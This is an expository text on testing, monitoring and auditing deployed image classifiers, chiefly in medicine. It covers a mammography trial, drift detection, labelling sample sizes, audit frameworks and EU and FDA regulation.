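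There is little published evidence on medical AI after the development stage. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for such studies and included only 18. Few of these followed systems in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology. The problems they reported included users deferring to the software and software that did not fit the way people worked. El Arab and colleagues did not search regulators' files or manufacturers' documents, so more unpublished evidence may exist.

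### A controlled trial

A randomised trial is worth running when errors can seriously harm people and the result depends on how the classifier and its users work together, as in breast cancer screening. For wildlife counts, a good external test and a silent period are usually enough, and a classifier that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need a trial.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software, as is normal in Sweden. A computer assigned each woman to a group after the staff had taken her images, so her group couldn't have affected how they took them.

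*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a rule for stopping the trial early. Screening normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The team feared that using one reader might lower this rate, and decided they could halt the trial if it fell to 3 per 1,000. They planned to check the rate once 80,000 women had enrolled, enough to tell the two rates apart reliably. Until then, they watched the share of women called back for more tests, since a drop could be an early sign of missed cancers.

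At a check partway through the trial, the software group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.1. The software group also had 44% fewer readings, and the trial continued.

Because some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, the main outcome was the number of interval cancers rather than the number of cancers detected. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, after a woman has been given the all-clear. They are also a good check for harmful shortcuts. If the software gave real tumours low scores because of an incidental cue, and the single reader missed them too, many of those women would later be diagnosed with interval cancers.

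Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, from about 106,000 women.

| | With the software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with the software. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the worst plausible case fell just inside the limit of 1.20. The trial supports the conclusion that the software was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that the software prevented interval cancers. The confidence interval is so wide because, even with so many women, there were only about 175 interval cancers in total.

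The trial also tested only one version of one software product, on mammograms taken with one model of machine and read at one centre. The software's developers had trained and tested it on images from more than ten countries and several manufacturers, which makes dependence on one machine less likely. But if the software did rely on some trace that that machine model leaves in its images, the trial could not have revealed this, because the trace was present for every woman. A clinic with different machines should still run its own external test and silent trial before using the software.

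## Monitoring a deployed classifier

A classifier that passes every test before release can still fail later if a cue it relies on stops accompanying the label. Some warning signs are visible as soon as an input arrives, but measuring accuracy requires the correct labels. In radiology, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often relies on manual, ad hoc methods such as informal user feedback and audits after the fact.

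### What a team can watch without labels

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs processed and rejected | A broken connection or a new file format | Wrong answers on the inputs that get through |
| Image quality | A dirty lens or untrained staff | Faults the quality check wasn't designed for |
| Mix of sites and devices | A new scanner or clinic | A change within one device, such as a software update |
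| Frequency of a suspected cue | Users are taking pictures differently | A change in which label the cue accompanies |
| Share of each answer | The threshold no longer suits the images, or the disease has become more common | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Confidence | Unfamiliar inputs | Confident mistakes |

Counting how often a classifier runs can show that it has stopped receiving images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging programs. Weekly runs of one program fell to zero because somebody had changed the description attached to its scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The team noticed the drop from a weekly email and a control chart, which plots each new value against limits based on past ones. Most of the 17 programs outline organs or process images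 instead of classifying them, but a classifier that received its images in the same way could stop for the same reason.

The team took longer to explain why a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck repeatedly failed to produce any output. Each failure looked like an isolated case, and the team learned only at the annual review in 2024 that many came from a new type of CT scanner, whose large images and thin slices the program could not handle. Tracking the failure rate separately for each scanner would probably have revealed the problem sooner, since the overall running average had stayed below 5%.

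Changing the imaging device can also alter a classifier's answers without causing a crash. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. The share of women flagged may therefore change when a clinic replaces its machines, even if the women screened are no different.

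Automated quality control can reject some unsuitable images, but it detects only the faults its developers planned for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for cleaning X-ray datasets before training, and similar checks could run on live images. The tool accepted 96.7% of good images but caught only 34.0% of poor ones, mainly because it failed to recognise scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, it caught all the remaining poor ones.

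They also found that a text field that can record the direction of view did so in only 56.5% of files. In 2.9% of those, it would have led a program to treat a side view as a frontal one. Records used to monitor the mix of views or devices therefore need the same spot checks as the records in a training dataset.

Rejection rates can differ between groups of people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease judged 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 too poor to grade, compared with 14.9% of those from younger patients. An accuracy figure that covered only the gradable photographs would not show this difference.

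Prediction rates revealed a problem with Google's breast-screening software during a silent trial at 12 sites in London (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). After about two weeks, the software would have called back 11.3% of women for more tests at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

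The team had set the threshold using images that were several years old. One likely cause of the shift was a newer model of mammography machine, which had a higher callback rate than its predecessor in the older data too (10.9% against 6.3%). Adjusting the threshold lowered the software's callback rates to 6.7% and 10%. The 10% rate was still about five points above the human reader's, and the target was a gap of no more than two points.

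The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong. A shortcut tied to the machine could have produced the same signal, though the study doesn't show that the software used one.

### A fall that these signals miss

Suppose the wheat-leaf app predicts "rust" whenever a thumb is holding the leaf, and half of all photographs show rust. In the first season, the presence or absence of a thumb matches the label in 90% of photographs. In the second, more farmers hold healthy leaves and more lay rusty ones on a table, so the match rate drops to 60%.

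| Out of 1,000 photographs | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, with a thumb | 450 | 300 |
| Rust, no thumb | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy, with a thumb | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy, no thumb | 450 | 300 |
| All photographs with a thumb | 500 | 500 |
| Photographs the app calls "rust" | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 600 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, but thumbs are as common as before, and the app answers "rust" just as often. Average confidence also stays the same, because the app's score depends only on the thumb. Comparing thumbs with answers doesn't reveal the drop either, since they match perfectly in both seasons.

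*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulation that gradually weakened the link between one feature and the label. The classifier got much worse, but none of the standard monitors gave a reliable alarm.

In the wheat example, photographs of rusty leaves without a thumb have gone from 5% of the total to 20%. A monitor that could recognise rust would detect this change, but the app's own outputs can't show it because the app doesn't use rust to classify photographs.

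The relation between inputs and labels can change while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that no calculation on the inputs alone can detect such a change. A team therefore needs to label a random sample of live cases at regular intervals.

### How many cases to label

A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed to detect a fall in accuracy from p₀, a fixed standard, to p₁:

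n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives about 315 cases. The fall in the wheat example is much larger, so fewer than 20 would be enough. If the 90% is itself an estimate from an earlier sample, the team needs about 685 cases in each of the two samples. All these figures assume independent cases, so the team needs more if many of the photographs come from the same camera.

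An audit of 315 cases has a 20% chance of missing a fall of this size, but if the fall persists, the chance that two audits in a row will miss it is only 4%. Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If accuracy stays at 90% all year, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of 12 monthly audits will show a statistically significant fall.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is good for detecting slow declines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* notes that it suits small, gradual changes better than methods that compare one window of time with another. Suppose 10% errors are normal and 15% are unacceptable. Each wrong answer adds 0.875 to a running total, and each right answer subtracts 0.125, but the total never goes below zero. On average, the total drifts down at 10% errors and up at 15%, and the team investigates when it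 passes a set threshold.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applied a related chart, which checks whether predicted probabilities match outcomes, to an image classifier trained without images of birds or planes. The chart gave a signal once birds and planes began to appear. But the researchers first had to correct the classifier's probabilities, because the raw ones triggered a signal even when nothing had changed.

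Rare groups are much harder to monitor, because a team needs about 315 cases from each group to detect the same fall in it. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the photographs, so the team would need to collect about 12,600 photographs at random to get that many.

The eye-disease classifier shows how long it can take to detect a drop in sensitivity. About once a quarter, the monitoring team randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all users of the classifier, and three specialists graded each image. Between January 2019 and July 2023, 4,537 of these images came from the hospital group that Brant and colleagues studied, but only 146 of those showed severe disease, or about eight a quarter. The classifier's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% (confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%). By the formula above, detecting a fall to 92% would take about 127 severe cases, or four years of sampling. The analysis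 also left out images on which the graders couldn't reach a consensus, and these were probably harder than average.

The breast-screening trial also found too few cancers to compare groups of women. Kelly and colleagues found only 73 in about two months. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would require 150 to 200 cancers found by screening in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group.

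Uneven sampling can reduce the amount of labeling needed. A team can label extra cases from a new scanner, a small clinic or images with a suspected cue, and give them less weight when calculating overall accuracy. It still needs the random sample, because the extra cases come only from groups that somebody has thought to check.

### Testing for any change in the inputs

Because labels are expensive, many teams also run statistical tests on unlabelled inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several of these, including one that trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

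1. Take equal numbers of old and new images, and split each set in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to label each image "old" or "new".
3. Test it on the second halves.
4. If it does better than guessing would explain, the inputs have changed.

The method resembles "Name That Dataset", but with periods in place of datasets.

A simpler approach compares the deployed classifier's own scores on old and new images. It detected more of the simulated shifts in small pictures of digits and objects, especially when there were few new images.

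| New images available | Shifts detected from the classifier's own scores | Shifts detected by the old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Comparing scores would not work for the wheat app, whose scores have the same distribution in both seasons. The old-versus-new classifier might work, since it uses the whole image. It also ranks images by how new they look, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the highest-ranked ones and checking the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. This takes few labels and can show whether a shift is harmful, but it can't replace a random sample because it covers only the most unusual images.

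The main weakness of these tests is that they also flag harmless changes. One test detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

More recent evaluations have found the same problem. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), five standard detectors easily distinguished old data from new on four tabular datasets, even though accuracy had not fallen by the 4.84 points the study counted as harmful. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that raised alarms about changes in genuine recordings as well as about fakes.

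*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used two chest X-ray classifiers to show that a monitor can raise an alarm when a classifier's internal features change but its outputs do not. If an output is one feature minus another, adding the same amount to both leaves the output unchanged. The researchers made six changes of this kind. A monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

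They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered X-rays, each raised an alarm in only 3% to 7% of tests, so most of the alarms reflected a real change, but they didn't show whether it was harmful.

Monitoring only the outputs is incomplete. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted errors in those probabilities, but a feature-based measure best predicted a fall in AUC. The two classifiers also had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. Two better networks gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs. On those networks, the feature monitor missed all six changes that Badea and colleagues designed to shift the outputs, including some that made the probabilities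 less accurate.

Checking images one at a time can be an unreliable way to detect distribution shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these. Tests on groups of 16 to 64 images generally detected this shift more often as the groups grew. Six methods that scored each image separately distinguished the two collections with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. When the threshold was set to identify 95% of the images from one collection correctly, these methods misidentified 83% to 88% of the images from the other.

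Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. D3M, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), checks for disagreement among models that all fit the original data. It needs no new labels, but its guarantees depend on assumptions, and its detection rate varied between runs. If all the models share a shortcut, they may agree on the wrong answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average loss has risen too far above its original level and limits the probability of a false alarm.

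Running many tests adds false alarms by chance. A team that tests 20 unchanged signals every week at the 5% level will get about one a week. Input tests can still give an early warning. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied chest X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. A sensible response to a shift alarm is to label more cases, since the alarm can't show whether accuracy has fallen.

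### Labels that arrive late or copy the classifier

The correct label for a case may not be known for years, and early labels can be misleading. In an earlier phase of their study, which used old mammograms, Kelly and colleagues found that the software's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when they included cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible in the original images, but a team that relied on the early labels would not have known how many the software missed.

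Until the labels arrive, a team can watch a substitute such as the callback rate. It should store each answer with its date and model version to match late labels to the right classifier. It should compare months after the same length of follow-up, because recent months otherwise look better than they are.

Labels can also include the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time, and doctors accept half of its mistakes as the official diagnoses. Its measured accuracy will be 92.5%. If its true accuracy falls to 70%, its measured accuracy will fall to 85%, which is only half as large a drop.

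Monitoring cannot detect missed cases if doctors check only the classifier's positive answers. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, the classifier flags 80 of them, and only flagged patients have a biopsy. The records will contain 80 cancers, all found by the classifier, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. It will still appear to be 100% if the classifier later flags only 60. A team that retrains the classifier on these records will label the missed patients as healthy, which may strengthen the shortcut that caused the misses.

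To avoid this, the people who label the audit sample should not see the classifier's answers, and the sample should include cases it called negative. This matters most when software works without human review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals cannot compare the software's answers with radiologists' reports once radiologists stop reading those X-rays. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software calls normal. Waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because users seldom report problems with medical devices.

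### What to do when an alarm goes off

An alarm can result from chance, a technical fault, a change in the patients or a shortcut. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting the thresholds for action in advance and looking for the precise cause before changing the model. A team can respond in four steps:

1. Confirm the problem. Check for changes in the files, routing and processing software, and then label a fresh random sample, since the cases that set off the alarm can't also confirm it.
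2. Contain the harm. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with temporary suspension if safety is at risk. A team may also be able to send cases from one scanner to human readers or go back to an earlier version, though that version may use the same shortcut. If mistakes could seriously hurt someone, this step should come first, and somebody must already have the authority to take it.
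3. Find the cue. Compare the errors by site, device, date and suspected cue, and then run counterfactual tests. For the wheat app, the errors would be healthy leaves with a thumb and rusty leaves without one. It also helps to know whether the disease has become more common or the images have changed, because a classifier should give more positive answers during an outbreak. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes software that separates these two kinds of change and recognises when both have happened.
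4. Repair and retest. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every test from before the original release. Moving the threshold, as the breast-screening team did, may bring the number of positive answers back down, but it leaves any shortcut in place. As with any repair, the final check needs new cases.

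## Assigning audits and monitoring across the lifecycle

Teams most easily miss a check when one hands a classifier to another. The developer may expect the hospital to test the classifier on a new scanner, while the hospital assumes the developer already has. The table below suggests who could do each check for a classifier whose mistakes can hurt people. A small team can merge some roles, but whoever can stop the project should not have a bonus or grant that depends on finishing it.

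| Stage | Check due | Evidence to keep | Who does it | Who can stop the project | What reopens the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Count suspected cues by label | Records for each sample, exclusions, list of suspects | Data team and the people who took the images | Data owner | Training data from a new site or device, new label definition |
| Before training | Dataset audit | Scores for each attribute, thresholds and their dates | An analyst who won't train the model | Head of development | Any change to the training data or labels |
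| Trained model | Test every suspected cue and search for others | Test images, results by group, suspects cleared | Developer's test team, with an outside auditor | Developer's head of safety | New model version, newly suspected cue |
| Repair | Retest on an unused certification set | Settings tried, results before and after | Someone who didn't choose the repair | Developer's head of safety | Any further adjustment |
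| External test | Test on sources that change the suspected cues | Confidence intervals, list of cues the new data left unchanged | Outside researchers or the deploying organisation | Deploying organisation's safety lead | New kind of site or device, new model version |
| Silent trial and supervised use | Test on live inputs, then with users | Hidden outputs, users' answers before and after | Deploying organisation | Head of the clinic or service | New imaging software, threshold or way of working |
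| Routine use | Label a random sample and follow up alarms | Dated results, alarms, near misses | Deploying organisation, with the developer pooling results | A named person on duty | Any alarm or change listed above |
| Retirement | Find datasets that use the classifier's answers as labels | Archived model, list of affected labels | Developer and deploying organisation | Data owner, who can block reuse | Plans to reuse the model or its labels |

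When a change means that one check must be repeated, the later checks usually must be repeated too. For example, if the makers of the wheat-leaf app decide that a single early spot now counts as "rust", different cues may accompany each label even though the photographs are the same, so the team has to repeat the checks, starting with the counts. A new scanner at a hospital requires only an external test and a silent trial, unless the developer also trains on its images.

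Software changes are the easiest to overlook. Kwong and colleagues tested a kidney classifier whose performance dropped to chance because the clinic's images were in a different file format. Few people would report that as a change to the classifier, so the deploying organisation's IT staff need a list of changes they must report, including updates to scanners and image archives.

### An audit inside the company

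Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an audit that a company's own staff carry out before releasing a product. It checks the product against the company's declared principles, such as fairness and safety, in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and what has happened with similar systems.
2. **Mapping.** They list everyone involved, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which is a list of foreseeable failures and their consequences.
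3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the product team has supplied the expected documents, including a datasheet and a model card.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a report. The company may decide to cancel the project.

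The interviews could reveal a cue that nobody recorded, such as the laboratory bench behind the wheat leaves, and the tests could then confirm it. For an imaginary photo booth that detects smiles, Raji and colleagues suggest counterfactual examples designed to confuse the model. But the auditors choose their tests from a list of foreseen failures, so a cue that nobody suspects could easily go undetected. The framework also has no step for measuring how well each recorded attribute predicts the label.

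The photo booth example accidentally shows why auditors should check documents against the data. The paper describes the people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. Those figures are almost certainly reversed, since most of the celebrities in CelebA are light-skinned.

Both of the paper's cases, the photo booth and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, are hypothetical. They show how to fill in the documents but are not evidence that the audit finds faults ordinary testing would miss.

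### An audit for medical software

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted the same five stages for medicine. Hospital staff can carry out their version even if they can't change the model:

1. **Scoping.** State what the software is for, how it should improve care and which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. **Mapping.** Trace the path of the data from the scanner to the decision. List what could go wrong, and score each risk for severity, likelihood and how easily staff would notice it.
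3. **Artifact collection.** Gather the datasheets, test data, earlier evaluations and, where possible, access to the model.
4. **Testing.** Look for features that the errors share, compare subgroups and alter inputs to see whether the predictions change.
5. **Reflection.** Decide whether to continue, add human checks, restrict the software or withdraw it. Then write a report and plan the next audit.

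This version is better at finding shortcuts. Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the software clearly reached it in a flawed way, so an auditor can't dismiss a shortcut just because it has done no harm yet. They also tell auditors to compare subgroups defined by the scanner or by traces of treatment, even if someone has to label these by hand. In one of their examples, a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on X-rays with chest drains and 0.77 on those without.

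The risk scores help the team decide what to test first, but they can rank a rare and deadly failure low. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months scores 4 for severity and 1 for occurrence. A milder but more common failure might score 2 and 3. If the team multiplies the scores, as is usual in an FMEA, the milder failure ranks higher, with 6 against 4. Liu and colleagues warn that the result is not a measure of safety. With a shortcut, the team also has to guess the occurrence score, because nobody knows how often a cue misleads the classifier until somebody tests it.

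Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the complete training data, since errors on training data reveal little about errors in use. That makes sense for finding errors but less for finding shortcuts, because an auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know how often a suspected cue appeared with each label in training. A table of these counts would be enough and would expose much less than the images.

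Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) audited a hip-fracture detector before clinical use. According to the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the audit identified several barriers to using it, including a fall in sensitivity at the preset threshold. The detector's error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% for hips with abnormal bones or joints.

The auditors noticed abnormal hips among the errors, then labelled all the abnormal hips to calculate the error rate. Because they chose this group after seeing the errors, 50% may be an overestimate. The result is also not evidence of a shortcut, since the detector may have had too few abnormal hips to learn from.

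One of the framework's authors carried out this audit, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary hospital would do one. Published evidence about routine use of either framework seems scarce. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of ways to manage bias, found no agreed guidance on the roles an audit team needs and no formal requirement for how often to audit.

### Who can see what

| Party | Access | Expertise | Incentive |
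|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, code and every version, but often little information from live use | Knows the model, but may not know local practice | Wants to release the product and avoid a recall |
| Deploying organisation | Live inputs, users and eventual outcomes, but rarely the training data | Knows its devices and routines, but may lack statisticians | Has to deal with the harm, but may have already paid for the software |
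| Outside auditor | Often only the outputs, unless a contract gives more | Can specialise and compare products, but may not know the site | Has less to gain from a release, but may want more work from the client |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and sometimes data | Sees many products, but has limited time for each | Protects the public, but faces pressure not to delay useful products |

No party can do the whole audit alone. The developer can count the training images that show a chest drain, for example, but the hospital knows whether its doctors will run the software before or after inserting one. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers, users and health-care managers carry out the audit together.

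They don't specify who should lead it. The work needs clinical, statistical and computing skills, which standard medical training doesn't combine. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a suitably skilled radiologist to audit its software regularly. This makes one person clearly responsible, but a radiologist with a full list of patients will need protected time for the audits.

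### The case for an outside auditor

An internal team decides which cues to suspect, which ones are legitimate and how large an effect matters. Each decision can make a product look safer than it is, even if nobody intends to mislead. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and say internal audits should be only one of several checks. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, so they knew internal auditing first-hand. They also describe an external audit of face-analysis systems that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

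The usual objection is confidentiality, since companies often treat their training data as a trade secret and hospitals have a duty to protect patients' records. Raji and colleagues argue that outside auditors can therefore see only a model's outputs, and often only after the product has harmed someone.

Liu and colleagues say that an auditor can get most of the benefit of direct access by submitting new cases and receiving the answers. That is true for most tests of a suspected cue, but not for dataset audits, gradient-based attribution maps or shortcut testing by retraining.

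One compromise is for the auditor to write the analysis code and for the developer to run it on the private data and return only counts and scores. The auditor would still need to inspect a random sample of the records in person, because otherwise any error in the developer's data would carry over into the auditor's report.

Cost is a reasonable objection to auditing low-risk products, but a weaker one for medical software. If three specialists each spend two minutes on each of the 315 images needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the review takes 31.5 hours of specialist time. Collecting and analysing the cases adds to the cost. Hospitals that use the same product could share the cost of testing common cues and pay separately only for local checks.

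### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. Many medical classifiers are high-risk because they are, or form part of, products that need third-party safety assessment. Some biometric systems also qualify because Annex III of the Act separately lists them as sensitive uses. A wheat-leaf app or a wildlife camera probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk.

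As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Duty | What the provider will have to do | What it leaves open about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use suitable data, examine it for harmful biases and address gaps | Whether to compare scanners, file formats or backgrounds between labels |
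| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Show that the system meets the requirements | Whether to list suspected cues and the tests of each one |
| Testing (Article 9) | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Whether an internal test set is enough |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | How many cases to label, and whether to split results by device |

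None of these articles specifically requires a counterfactual test, a test with the object removed or an independent audit for shortcuts. Article 10, as published by the law firm activeMind.legal, comes closest. It calls for data that is "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination. A regulator could reasonably argue that this covers a classifier that misses disease because of a hospital tag. It is less clear how hard a provider must search for a cue that nobody has noticed.

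Article 72, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires active and systematic monitoring, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Although the article isn't named in the postponement, in practice the monitoring duty presumably has to wait as well, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those start on the later dates. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

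Technical standards may eventually make these duties more specific. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, the EU had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

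A company that puts a classifier on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage companies from fixing shortcuts, because retraining a classifier to remove one might count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once. Medical-device law still applies in the meantime.

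The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check for some shortcuts. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and when other data would not be enough. But they must not let other parties access the data, which could exclude an independent auditor. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A team repeating the test on a later version may therefore have to collect the data again.

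### American rules and planned changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical classifiers as devices. A company normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has let companies seek advance approval for specific changes through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

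This removes a reason to delay repairs, but a loosely written plan could allow a new shortcut. Suppose a plan lets a company add images from new scanners and release the retrained model if its AUC doesn't fall. If most of the images from one new scanner show disease, the model could learn to treat signs of that scanner as evidence of disease and still meet this condition. The plan should therefore require enough healthy and diseased cases from each scanner, and limit the false positive and false negative rates on each one. It should also require the company to repeat its tests for shortcuts it has already confirmed.

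The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to use recommends that companies describe their data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan for changes in performance after release. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so it does not require companies to run any particular test for shortcuts. The agency can still ask for more evidence when it reviews a device.

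A hospital can set its own requirements in the purchase contract without waiting for either set of rules to become more specific. The contract can require error counts by label and device, a way to submit the hospital's own test images, a list of known failures and notice before any new version goes live. It can also require the supplier to keep the previous version available until the hospital has tested the new one.
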